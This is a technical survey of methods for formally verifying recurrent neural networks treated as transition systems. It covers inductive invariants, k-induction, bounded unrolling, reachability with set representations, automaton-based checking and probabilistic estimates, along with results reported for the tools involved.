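# Inductive invariants for verifying recurrent neural networks as transition systems

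## Networks with memory as transition systems, and what a safe inductive invariant is

A recurrent neural network has a memory. It processes a sequence one element at a time, and after each element it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it uses in the calculation for the next element. Engineers use such networks when earlier inputs are relevant to later ones, as in speech recognition. Formal verification aims to prove, rather than test, that a system never does what its designers have ruled out. Long running times make a network with memory hard to check by testing. Each test covers one input sequence of limited length, but the network may run for months in use, and a hidden state that drifts slowly can become unsafe long after the point where the longest test ended.

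An inductive invariant avoids this by requiring a check of only one step. It is a set of memory values chosen so that, if the memory is in the set, no permitted input can move it out in one step. If the memory starts in the set, it therefore stays there forever, and if the set contains no unsafe values, the network is always safe. Inductive invariants are a well-established way to reason about loops in software verification, and Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) applied them to recurrent networks in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*.

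### Transition systems

A transition system consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation s → s′ that holds when s′ can come directly after s. A safety question adds a set of error states, which the safety property forbids. A state is reachable if a finite chain of zero or more steps leads to it from an initial state. The system is safe if no error state is reachable.

The University of Washington's *Lecture 4 and 7* illustrates this with a robot on a grid of integer points. The robot starts at (0, 5), and at each step it moves either north, from (x, y) to (x, y + 1), or southeast, to (x + 1, y − 1). The error states are the points within distance 3 of the origin. The sum x + y starts at 5, a north move raises it by one, and a southeast move leaves it unchanged, so it is always at least 5. At any error state the sum is at most about 4.24, so the robot never reaches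 one. There are infinitely many routes, too many to check individually, but this proof only needs to consider the two kinds of move.

### The network as a transition system

The simplest recurrent networks, often called vanilla networks, update their memory by the rule

h′ = ReLU(W x + H h + b)

Here x is the current input, h the memory before the step and h′ the memory after it. W and H are matrices of trained weights, b is a vector of trained constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Jacoby and colleagues use a toy network whose memory is a single number, updated by the rule h′ = ReLU(h + x). If the memory starts at 0, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the memories 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

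A network with memory can be treated as a transition system whose state is the memory. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes this system as an infinite automaton, since the memory ranges over real numbers. The initial state is the memory's value before the first input, usually all zeros.

The input is not part of the state and is not known in advance, so the standard treatment makes it a free choice. Let A(x) be the input assumption, which limits what the network may receive at each step. Then h → h′ holds if *some* x that satisfies A(x) turns h into h′. Hardware verifiers do the same. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) keeps input variables separate from state variables and counts one state as a successor of another if at least one input allows the step. Although the network is deterministic, the transition system usually is not, because one memory state can have many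 possible successors. A safety proof therefore covers every permitted sequence of inputs, including sequences that no real microphone would produce.

Sometimes the state must include more than the network's memory. An assumption such as "two successive inputs differ by at most 0.1" links two steps, so the state must also hold the previous input. Similarly, with inputs between −3 and 3, the memory of the toy network is at most 3t after t steps, a bound that can't be expressed unless the state includes t. Jacoby and colleagues therefore define a state as a pair of the network's values and a step number that increases by one at every transition.

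Most safety properties concern the output. In the simplest designs, the network computes its output from the new memory alone, so the error states are the memories whose output the property forbids. For the toy network, whose output equals its memory, Jacoby and colleagues ask whether five inputs between −3 and 3 can produce an output of 16 or more. They cannot, because the largest possible output is five times 3, or 15.

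### Which networks have a state of fixed size

Vanilla networks carry the same number of memory values however long the input runs. So do LSTM and GRU networks, two widely used designs with gates, meaning small calculations that set how much of the old memory survives each step. Newer models return to the same pattern. State-space models such as Mamba also process inputs of any length with a constant-size state, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, write the core of such a layer as

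h′ = a h + u

separately for each number in the memory, with a at least 0 and less than 1. In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified GRU, the coefficients a and u depend on the input to the layer and never on h. In an LSTM or GRU the gates depend on h as well, which makes the step harder to analyse. The Mamba-type layers of Xie and Alanwar also include a short convolution over the latest four inputs, so strictly the state has to hold the three previous inputs of every layer alongside h. That is still a fixed amount.

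Transformers, the design behind most large language models, have a memory that grows with the input. Their attention layers store two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (a word or piece of a word) so far. *Priming* (2026) distinguishes this "eidetic memory", which retains everything exactly, from the "fading memory" of a state-space model, which compresses the whole past into a bounded space. One can still call a transformer a transition system, but its states are lists that grow with every step. A box, which gives one lower and one upper bound for each number in the state, would need new bounds at every token.

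Many current models are hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, has 24 layers with a recurrent state and 8 attention layers. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) reports that the recurrent layers hold about 12.6 million numbers at any sequence length, while the attention layers add 16,384 numbers per token. The two memories are the same size at about 768 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the attention layers hold 1.6 billion numbers. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) mentions an intermediate design, a form of attention whose state grows only with the logarithm of the length. For a hybrid, a fixed set of memory values can describe the recurrent layers but not the whole model.

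### The three conditions

Let I be a set of states, and write I(h) for "h lies in I". Write Init(h) for "h is initial" and E(h) for "h is an error state". For a vanilla network, I is a safe inductive invariant if the following hold for all h and x:

1. Init(h) ⇒ I(h)
2. I(h) and A(x) ⇒ I(ReLU(W x + H h + b))
3. I(h) ⇒ not E(h)

The first condition requires I to contain every initial state. The second, the one-step condition, requires that no permitted input lead from a state in I to a state outside it. A set that meets both is an inductive invariant, and one that also meets the third is safe. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (V K, Vizel and colleagues, 2019), a paper on digital circuits, uses the name "safe inductive invariant". *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) states the same conditions for a closed loop,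 where a network and its environment each take the other's output as input.

To prove that the conditions exclude error states, let hₙ be any reachable state, and let h₀ → h₁ → … → hₙ be a chain that leads to it from an initial state h₀. We show by induction on n that hₙ lies in I.

- If n = 0, the state is initial, and condition 1 puts it in I.
- If n is larger, the claim already holds for chains of n − 1 steps, so hₙ₋₁ lies in I. Some permitted input x turns hₙ₋₁ into hₙ. By condition 2, hₙ lies in I too.

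Every reachable state therefore lies in I, and by condition 3 none of them is an error state. ∎

The proof places no limit on n, so the result holds for any number of steps. The converse is also true. If a system is safe, its set of reachable states is a safe inductive invariant, because it contains the initial states, no step leaves it, and it contains no error state. A system is therefore safe exactly when a safe inductive invariant exists. This equivalence is of limited practical help, because the reachable set of a network may have no description short enough to write down, and the automatic search for invariants is in general undecidable.

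A set can contain every reachable state and still fail condition 2. Such a set is an over-approximation of the reachable states, which many texts simply call an invariant. For example, the robot never enters the circle, so the region outside the circle contains every point it can reach. But (0, −4) is also in that region, and a north move from there leads to (0, −3), which is within distance 3 of the origin. A step that leaves the candidate set in this way is a counterexample to induction. The robot can never reach (0, −4), but the condition "outside the circle" does not exclude it. The remedy in the University of Washington lecture is to strengthen the candidate by adding constraints until it excludes the starting point of the bad step, and then to check again. The condition "x + y is at least 5" excludes (0, −4), and no move leaves the region it defines.

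### What a feedforward verifier decides

Condition 2 is usually the hard one to check for a network, because it involves all the weights. But it concerns only a single step, and within that step the old memory is another input. The update, with inputs h and x and output h′, is therefore an ordinary feedforward network (one without memory), and tools for verifying such networks have existed for years.

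A feedforward verifier takes a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and searches for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) along with the input. Otherwise it returns UNSAT. Users write the *forbidden* outcome into Q, so UNSAT means that the network never produces it for inputs satisfying P. For example, to check that inputs up to 5 always give outputs below 20, the user sets P to "input at most 5" and Q to "output at least 20". For a four-neuron example network of Jacoby and colleagues, the result is SAT, because the input −10 gives the output 20. With ReLU networks and linear conditions, this problem is NP-complete, and the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

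*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition for these tools, which uses the same convention. In practice, a tool can also time out or answer "unknown", which scores nothing. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input, which the organisers then run through the network. This checks a SAT answer directly, but an UNSAT answer still depends on the tool's reasoning.

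For the one-step check, P requires that h lies in I and that x satisfies the input assumption, N is the update, and Q requires that h′ lies outside I. If I is a box over n numbers, Q is 2n inequalities joined by "or", one for each bound that h′ could violate. UNSAT establishes condition 2, and if the other two conditions also hold, the network is safe at every time step. SAT returns a counterexample to induction, but here that does not mean the network is unsafe, because the verifier may choose an h in I that no sequence of inputs leads to.

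### A true bound that is not inductive

A network with one memory number is enough to show the problem. Let

h′ = ReLU(2h + x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 0

and let h start at 0. The error states are those with h greater than 1.

From h = 0, the update gives ReLU(x), which is 0 because x is never positive. The only reachable state is therefore h = 0, so "h ≤ 1" holds at every step of every permitted run.

The claim is not inductive, however. A verifier given it as a one-step check returns SAT, because h = 1 with x = 0 leads to h′ = 2. Any allowed h above 1/2 is also a counterexample when x = 0. Tightening the bound to h ≤ 1/2 excludes those starting points, but h = 1/2 then leads to h′ = 1, outside the new set. Every positive bound c fails in the same way because h = c leads to h′ = 2c, so a tool that halves the bound after each failure never finishes.

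The claim "h = 0" is a safe inductive invariant because the initial state satisfies it, every permitted input takes 0 to 0, and 0 is not an error state. It is the only one this network has, even though the property allows a whole interval of values. If a safe inductive invariant contained some positive h, then with x = 0 at every step it would also have to contain 2h, 4h, 8h and so on, which eventually exceed 1 and are therefore error states.

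*k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) calls a formula F an inductive strengthening of a property P if "F and P" is inductive. Here, "h = 0" is an inductive strengthening of "h ≤ 1". Strengthening is often necessary because an inductive proof has to cover every state that satisfies the property, and most systems have large unreachable regions where the proof fails for reasons unrelated to safety. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a loop counter that is always positive in practice, although the induction also has to deal with negative values. It concludes that the key to success is to exclude as many unreachable states as possible.

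Su and colleagues give a circuit with the same difficulty, in which two registers, d1 and d2, should always be equal. At each clock tick, d1 receives r1 + r2 and d2 receives r3 + r4, where the four r registers hold sums of the same three inputs grouped differently. The property d1 = d2 is true but not inductive, because a solver may start from a state where d1 = d2 but r1 + r2 ≠ r3 + r4. The proof succeeds once r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 is added to the invariant.

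### k-induction, and why it fails here

There is a way to strengthen the proof without inventing a new set, and it often succeeds. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, gave an early full account of it. Choose a number k. A property P is k-inductive if two things hold:

- *Base case:* P holds in the first k states of every run, that is, in every state reachable in at most k − 1 steps.
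- *Step:* whenever k successive states all satisfy P, every possible next state satisfies P.

Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. With a larger k, a state that satisfies P but can step to a violation blocks the proof only if it comes at the end of k consecutive states that satisfy P. Raising k never loses a proof, because every k-inductive property is also (k + 1)-inductive. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) describes k-induction as allowing a simpler invariant in exchange for a more complex check. For a network, the check contains k copies of the update instead of one.

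V K and colleagues give the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 64 and then resets, with the property that it stays below 66. Ordinary induction fails at 65, which satisfies the property but leads to 66. However, no state leads to 65, because 64 goes back to 0. So 65 can never be the second of two successive states, and the property is 2-inductive. The property of the circuit with registers d1 and d2 can also be proved with k = 2, because the two sums agree after one tick from any state.

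Networks can also have properties that 2-induction proves but ordinary induction does not. Suppose two memory numbers delay the input, with h₁′ = ReLU(x) and h₂′ = ReLU(h₁), where x is between 0 and 1 and both numbers start at 0. The property is h₂ ≤ 1. Ordinary induction fails because the state h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0 satisfies the property, but the next state has h₂ = 5. 2-induction succeeds because h₁ is at most 1 after any step, which keeps h₂ at most 1 after the following step.

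What these cases share is that the harmful unreachable states do not last. Within a step or two the system either corrects them or runs out of ways to have arrived there. The doubling network has harmful states that last as long as anyone likes. For any k, start at h = 2^−(k−1) and keep x = 0:

| k | k successive states, all at most 1 | next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 2 |
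| 4 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 2 |

The property is not k-inductive for any k. The base case always holds because the real memory stays at 0, but the step always fails because the chain of k states satisfies "h ≤ 1" throughout and then h jumps to 2.

Because plain k-induction is incomplete, Sheeran and colleagues restricted it to chains in which no state occurs twice. Gurfinkel and Ivrii explain in *K-Induction without Unrolling* that, for finite systems, neither induction nor plain k-induction can prove every true property, but with the restriction every true property is k-inductive for some k. In the doubling network, the restriction rules out the chains in which x = −1 keeps the memory at 1, since these repeat a state. It does not rule out the chains in the table, since doubling a positive number never returns to an earlier value. The result for finite systems does not apply to this network,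 because a memory of real numbers has infinitely many states.

In principle, some k must eventually be large enough, because a computer stores only finitely many numbers. But standard double-precision arithmetic has 2^52 numbers from 1/2 up to 1, about 4.5 quadrillion, and suitable inputs take the memory through all of them without repetition before x = 0 sends it from 1 to 2. So k would have to be larger than 2^52, and the check would need a copy of the network for every step. If "h = 0" is supplied, the check needs only one copy.

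## The view that a proof for a fixed number of steps is enough

On the doubling network, k-induction fails only in the induction step, and the base case holds for every k. Some researchers therefore use only the base case. They fix a horizon, the number of steps the proof has to cover, and check whether any permitted inputs lead to an error state within it.

### The case for a horizon

Many recurrent networks process only short sequences. A speech classifier, for example, receives a clip, outputs a label and resets its memory before the next clip. If no clip is longer than 200 steps, there is no need to prove anything about later steps.

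Some properties can also be proved only for a bounded number of steps. The memory of the toy network h′ = ReLU(h + x), with inputs between −3 and 3, stays below 16 for five steps, but six inputs of 3 in a row take it to 18. No safe inductive invariant exists here, because the memory can reach the error states. The five-step proof is still useful to someone who never runs the network for longer.

An exact bounded search starts from the initial state, so every state in it is reachable, and a violation comes with the input sequence that causes it. An engineer can replay that sequence on the network. A counterexample to induction doesn't provide such a sequence, since it may start from a memory that never occurs. Bounded search also doesn't require anyone to guess a strengthening. For the doubling network, it calculates a memory of 0 at every step up to the horizon without being given "h = 0"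 in advance.

### Unrolling

The most direct way to search is to turn the recurrent network into one without memory:

1. Make a copy of the update for step 1. Its inputs are the initial memory and x₁, and its output is h₁.
2. Make a second copy with the same weights. Its inputs are h₁ and x₂, and its output is h₂.
3. Continue until there are T copies, and attach the output layer to the last one.

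For three steps of the toy network, starting from 0, this gives h₃ = ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + x₂) + x₃). This is an ordinary function of three inputs, so any feedforward verifier can analyze it.

With n memory numbers, T copies contain nT neurons. The strictly layered format that many verifiers expect needs more, because x₃ has to pass through the layers for steps 1 and 2 before the network uses it. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) gives two constructions. "Input on start" multiplies all inputs by their weights in the first layer and passes the products along, which takes nT(T + 1)/2 neurons. "Input on demand" passes the raw inputs along and multiplies each when its turn comes, which takes nT + mT(T − 1)/2 neurons if each input has m numbers. With 16 memory numbers, 2 input numbers and 8 steps, "input on start" takes 576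 neurons and "input on demand" takes 184. Akintunde and colleagues proved that both constructions give exactly the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of length T.

Their tool, RNSVerify, checks a closed loop of network and environment. The network's action at each step depends on all its observations so far, so the tool adds a new unrolling for every step, and eight steps require 36 copies of the update. It encodes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In this encoding, those variables are 0 or 1 and indicate whether each ReLU is active.

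In the benchmark, a network with 16 memory values was meant to keep a simulated pendulum upright by pushing left or right. The pendulum starts at most π/64 to the right of vertical, and the tool checked whether it could be more than an angle ε to the left after n steps. Increasing n from one to eight raised the number of constraints from 336 to 6,181 with input on demand, and to 13,881 with input on start. The longest run took 32 seconds with input on demand and 693 seconds with input on start. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, the tool found a real failure in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes left three times and lets it fall.

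Akintunde and colleagues proved that the procedure returns "true" exactly when the system satisfies the property. In the pendulum example, that system contains a piecewise linear approximation of the pendulum's physics, so the proof doesn't directly cover the exact physics. Each query also concerned only the state after exactly n steps, so a "true" for eight steps doesn't show that the property holds at step seven. Checking every step up to a horizon takes one query per step.

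### Carrying sets forward

Calculating the set of memories the network could have at each step avoids the copies. For the toy network with inputs between −3 and 3, the memory lies between 0 and 3 after one step, 0 and 6 after two, and 0 and 15 after five. This proves the bound of 16 with one pass through the update per step.

Intervals lose information when there is more than one memory number. Suppose two numbers both receive ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1. They are always equal, but the intervals only bound each between 0 and 1, so they allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. The next step starts from this larger set and enlarges it further. Most of the work since 2019 has been on set descriptions that avoid such losses without too much computation.

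*POPQORN* (2019), an early system of this kind for vanilla networks, LSTMs and GRUs, uses linear bounds. If the input v of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output lies between the parallel lines s·v and s·(v − l), where s = u/(u − l). Substituting such lines backwards from the output to the first step gives a linear function of all the inputs, whose largest value is easy to calculate. Ryou, Chen and colleagues tightened these bounds in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Their verifier, Prover, finds several candidate bounds for each update by sampling and optimisation, then uses gradient descent to combine them in the way that best helps to prove the property. They applied it to speech classifiers, including the preprocessing that turns sound into the network's inputs.

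Both methods over-approximate, so if the bounds exclude an error, no error occurs within the horizon. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and a counterexample is no longer guaranteed to be real.

### Star sets and the comparison with RnnVerify

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents an exact method and a fast approximate one. A star set has a centre c, direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. For the two equal memory numbers above, a star set with the single direction (1, 1) and a coefficient between 0 and 1 describes the possible memories exactly.

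One step of a vanilla network takes three operations:

1. Multiply the centre and the directions by the memory weights H, and add b to the centre.
2. Add the star set of permitted inputs, multiplied by W. Its directions and constraints join the existing ones, so the star still records which inputs lead to which memory.
3. Apply the ReLU to one memory number at a time. If that number can be both positive and negative within the star, cut the star in two at zero and set the number to 0 in the negative part.

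The cuts take the most computation. In the worst case, a network with n memory numbers and p outputs has 2^(nT + p) stars after T steps. In practice, the number varies widely between inputs. When a small speaker-recognition network was tested on 25 inputs for 20 steps, ten inputs never needed more than one star, while one needed 4,181. Two of the 25 inputs took 87% of the total running time. The exact method was still about ten times faster than RNSVerify on average at 20 steps.

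The approximate method always encloses both parts in one star instead of cutting. It adds a coefficient y for the ReLU's output, and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ s·(v − l) form a triangle. It then returns "robust" or "unknown".

Tran and colleagues compared this with RnnVerify, the tool of Jacoby and colleagues, which bounds each memory value by a function of time and has a solver check the bound. They used six of its speaker-recognition networks and asked whether the label at the last step can change if every input number may move by up to 0.01 at every step. The inputs were 25 randomly generated vectors, each repeated at every step. These are not recordings of speech, so the results compare the tools and tell us little about speaker recognition. At 20 steps, using the tightest setting of the approximate method, they found:

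| Memory numbers in the two layers | Proved by RnnVerify (of 25) | Average time | Proved with star sets (of 25) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 25 | 5.0 s | 23 | 0.08 s |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 8.3 s | 9 | 92 s |
| 4 and 0 | 12 | 151 s | 25 | 0.13 s |
| 4 and 2 | 15 | 14 s | 18 | 14 s |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 2.6 s | 21 | 509 s |
| 8 and 0 | 2 | 14 s | 17 | 11 s |

There were 2,850 queries over all lengths from 2 to 20 steps. Star sets, the bounded method, proved 2,463 of them, and RnnVerify proved 2,191. With the fastest setting, which estimates the range of each ReLU's input instead of calculating it by linear programming, star sets proved 1,978. Their speed depends heavily on the network. With four memory numbers in each layer, star sets took 0.07 seconds at 5 steps and 509 seconds at 20, whereas RnnVerify took 6 seconds at 5 steps and under 3 at 20.

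The two tools also give contradictory results, which matters more than the totals. On the small network, RnnVerify reported all 25 inputs robust at every length, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. When Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported all 25 robust. At least one of the tools must be wrong or set up wrongly, and this last result suggests that it is RnnVerify. The evidence in the paper is a plot of output ranges in which a wrong speaker can score highest. Replaying one counterexample through the network would settle the matter. Until someone resolves it, some of the 2,191 proofs that RnnVerify reported may be false.

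In the exact results, input 8 has a counterexample at 5 steps but a proof at 10, 15 and 20. These results are consistent because each robustness query checks only the label at its own last step. A proof for 20 steps therefore doesn't cover a clip that ends after 5, and a classifier that accepts clips of any length up to 20 needs a proof for each length.

All these networks are tiny. The largest has eight memory numbers, against 12.6 million in the recurrent layers of the Qwen hybrid described earlier.

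### Hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes to avoid a list of star sets that can grow exponentially. A hybrid zonotope resembles a star set, except that some of its coefficients can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of these binary coefficients selects one piece of the set, so nine of them can describe up to 512 pieces. A ReLU whose input can have either sign adds one binary coefficient, four ordinary coefficients and three equations, so the description grows in proportion to the number of such ReLUs. Checking whether the set touches the error states can still take exponential time, because a solver has to search through the settings of the binary coefficients with a mixed-integer program.

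To limit the computation, the user can cap the number of switches. The method ranks all undecided ReLUs, across all layers and steps, by the area of their triangles. It treats those with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the others with their triangles. Raising the cap can only shrink the resulting set, and a high enough cap makes it exact.

Zhang and Xu store pairs that link each starting state to the state it leads to after t steps. They can use these pairs to find both the reachable states and every starting state that leads into a chosen error region. Seeing all the bad starting states helps an engineer make repairs, whereas a solver would normally return only one failing run.

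Zhang and Xu's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory numbers approximates the motion of the carts, and another with 8 approximates their controller. Over five time points, 0.1 seconds apart, at most nine ReLUs were undecided, so a cap of nine gave exact sets, while a cap of two gave visibly larger ones. Zhang and Xu give no running times and no comparison with other tools, so the example shows that the construction works but not how far it scales. The proof is also about the two networks, and would apply to the real carts only with a separate bound on how far the first network departs from their motion.

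### Splitting where the bounds are loose

Starting with linear bounds and tightening them is still the practical choice for wider networks and longer sequences. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts with the bounds of *POPQORN*. If these fail to prove that the correct label always scores highest, the method picks one neuron at one time step whose input can have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. The ReLU is linear within each case, so bounding it adds no error. The method then recalculates the bounds for all later steps, and the proof succeeds if both cases succeed.

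Lin and Hong illustrate this with a two-step network. Without splitting, the bounds put the correct label's score at 0.18 or more and its best rival's at 0.21 or less, so the rival might win. One neuron at step 1 has an input between −0.04 and 0.09, so the method splits on its sign. In the positive case, the correct label scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19. In the negative case, the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17. The correct label wins in both cases, so the method doesn't need to split another undecided neuron at step 2. Early splits help more because an error at step 1 feeds into every later step.

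Splitting every undecided neuron would take exponential time, so Lin and Hong rank the neurons with SHAP, which estimates how much each one contributes to the correct label's score. They keep the top five and allow at most 31 splits.

They tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on the first 50 examples of each dataset, using images cut into 8 to 32 pieces and pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. For each example they increased the permitted input change by 0.001 at a time until the plain bounds failed, then tried splitting at that size. With ReLU networks of 64 hidden units, splitting completed 32 of 50 failed image proofs at 8 steps and 12 of 50 at 32 steps. For pen strokes, it completed 10 of 50 at 30 steps and 3 of 50 at 45. LSTMs with 8 hidden units showed a similar decline, from 38 of 49 proofs at 2 steps to 15 of 50 at 7.

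A rescued proof is a modest gain by this measure, since it covers an input change only 0.001 larger than one the plain bounds had already handled. The trend with length is more informative. Each extra step adds error while the number of splits stays fixed, so splitting helps less on longer sequences. This weakens the case for fixed-horizon proofs as the horizon grows. A success is still a full proof for the given example, length and input change, but after a failure the network may or may not be robust.

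### A finite automaton as a stand-in

Another approach treats the network as a black box and doesn't describe its memory, but gives up certainty about safety. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) consider networks that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. The specification is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. An error is a word that the network accepts and the specification rejects.

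Their algorithm learns a second automaton as a stand-in for the network:

1. Ask the network about selected words, and build a small automaton consistent with its answers.
2. Use model checking, an exhaustive search of the automaton's states, to find a word that the stand-in accepts and the specification rejects.
3. If there is such a word, run it through the network. If the network accepts it too, report a real error. Otherwise, correct the stand-in and return to step 2.
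4. If there is no such word, draw random words and look for one that the network accepts and the stand-in rejects. If one turns up, correct the stand-in and return to step 2. If none does, report "property satisfied".

The procedure's error reports are certain, but "property satisfied" means only that, with high probability, a randomly drawn word is very unlikely to be an error. The random words end with a fixed probability p after each letter, so their average length is 1/p − 1 and very long words are rare. The stand-in has loops and accepts words of unlimited length, but the guarantee gives almost no weight to the long runs that people want inductive invariants for. The procedure may also never stop, because a recurrent network can recognise patterns that no finite automaton can.

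Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate 30 random automata and checked them against 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Method | Errors found in | Average time | Average length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing alone | 122 cases | 92 s | 111 letters |
| Learn a full automaton first, then check it | 30 cases | 444 s | 7 letters |
| Check while learning | 109 cases | 21 s | 11 letters |

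Random testing found the most errors, so the stand-in's advantages are speed and short counterexamples. A loop in the stand-in can also reveal a family of errors. In one network, the word *abcee* was an error and *abce* formed a loop. Repeating the loop up to 100 times before the final *e* produced 100 words, and the network wrongly accepted all of them. Such families were found for 81 of the 109 errors. They provide evidence about long runs that a search limited to five steps would have missed.

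They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but the algorithm found an error of length two in each one, taking 0.41 seconds on average. In each case, the network had accepted a contact between two people who had never met.

### Estimating how often a policy goes wrong

A yes-or-no answer can be uninformative because two robot controllers may both be "unsafe" even though one fails from half of its possible memories and the other from one in a thousand. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents a tool, RNN-ProVe, that estimates the share of possible memories from which the network chooses a forbidden action in a given situation, such as when a robot is standing next to an obstacle.

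Unreachable states are again the difficulty, because most uniformly sampled memories could never occur. RNN-ProVe records pairs of situation and memory while the network is being trained, and uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether a memory can occur in a given situation. It then samples memories at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts forbidden actions among the rest. The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its true value. For a total error of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, about 10,400 accepted memories are enough, plus as many examples to test the classifier.

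On a 4×4 grid with obstacles, RNN-ProVe used a million samples to estimate a violation rate of 1.42% in 0.03 seconds. A linear-bounds method gave 1.44% in 223 seconds. Without the classifier, RNN-ProVe's estimate was 23.87%, so nearly all of the apparent failures came from memories the robot never has. On a 16×16 grid with 12 memory numbers, RNN-ProVe reported 0.79%, while the linear-bounds method did not finish within 45 minutes.

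None of this proves that a network is safe. The stated margin on the 16×16 grid is 2.61 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero or above 3%. The rate is also a share of memories, and some memories occur far more often than others, so it may differ from how often the robot fails in use. The classifier also covers only the memories that came up in training.

The margin may be too small. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of the test data. If it is wrong equally often on the million sampled memories, it makes 16,400 mistakes, but it accepted only about 127,000 memories. If most of these mistakes are wrong acceptances, they could make up as much as 13% of the memories used for the estimate, but the theorem's margin includes only 1.64 points for them.

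## The view that a simple bound should be guessed and checked by a solver

Unrolling and set-based methods both take more work as the number of steps grows. Jacoby and colleagues wanted a check whose size does not depend on the number of steps. They guess a simple formula that bounds the network's memory at each step. Their tool, RnnVerify, then uses Marabou, a verifier for feedforward ReLU networks, to check whether the formula is an inductive invariant. If it is, the formula can replace the whole history of the run.

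### The snapshot network

A query to RnnVerify consists of a recurrent network N, a condition P on its inputs, a condition Q describing the forbidden outputs, and a horizon T. The correct answer is SAT if some permitted input sequence produces a forbidden output within T steps. For the toy network h′ = ReLU(h + x), P limits x to between −3 and 3, Q is "output at least 16", and T is 5.

To answer such a query without copying the network, Jacoby and colleagues build what they call a snapshot network:

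1. Replace each memory number with an ordinary input, m, that has the same weights.
2. Add an input t for the step number. It feeds into no neuron, but the conditions can refer to it.
3. Require t to lie between 1 and T, and m to satisfy an invariant I that limits the memory in terms of t.
4. Keep P and Q as they were.

The result describes a single step at an unspecified time t, where m is the memory before that step, so m is 0 at t = 1. Suppose the invariant I is m ≤ 3(t − 1). The verifier then looks for values of t, m and x that satisfy the conditions and make ReLU(m + x) at least 16. The output is largest at t = 5, where m can be 12 and x can be 3. That gives 15, so the verifier returns UNSAT.

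The snapshot network has only one more neuron than the original, whether the horizon is 5 steps or 500, because the horizon appears only as a number in one constraint.

A lemma connects the two queries: if I really is an invariant and the snapshot query is UNSAT, then the recurrent query is UNSAT too. Jacoby and colleagues omit the proof, but it is short. Suppose some permitted run produced a forbidden output at step t. Its memory before that step would satisfy I, because every reachable memory does, and its input would satisfy P. These values of t, m and x would therefore be a solution of the snapshot query, which contradicts UNSAT. ∎

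The converse does not hold, because the verifier may use a memory state that the invariant I allows but the network never has. It also treats t as a real number, so it includes times such as 2.5. These extra cases can prevent the verifier from proving a true property, but they never lead it to prove a false one.

The conditions can depend on time. For example, P could require the input to lie between 4t and 5t, and Q could apply to a single step. More complicated conditions, such as one on the larger of two inputs, may need a few extra neurons.

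### Checking the guess

The lemma is useful only if I is an invariant, so RnnVerify has to prove that first. The initial state is easy to check because the memory starts at 0. For the one-step check, the verifier assumes that the bound holds before step t and searches for a permitted input that breaks it before step t + 1.

In the toy network, m is at most 3(t − 1) and x is at most 3, so the new memory is at most 3t. This is the limit for the next step, so the check succeeds. The query must require t to be at least 1, a condition that Jacoby and colleagues omit from their printed version. Without it, the verifier could return t = −1 and m = −6 as a counterexample, since the new memory would be 0 and the limit −3.

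This bound is inductive at every t, not only up to t = 5. But because its slope is positive, it eventually passes any fixed limit, so it can prove that the output stays below 16 only for a finite number of steps, just as an unrolled proof does. A bound with zero slope has no such restriction. A comparison between two outputs can also hold forever if the lower bound on one starts above the upper bound on the other and rises at least as fast.

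### Searching for a slope

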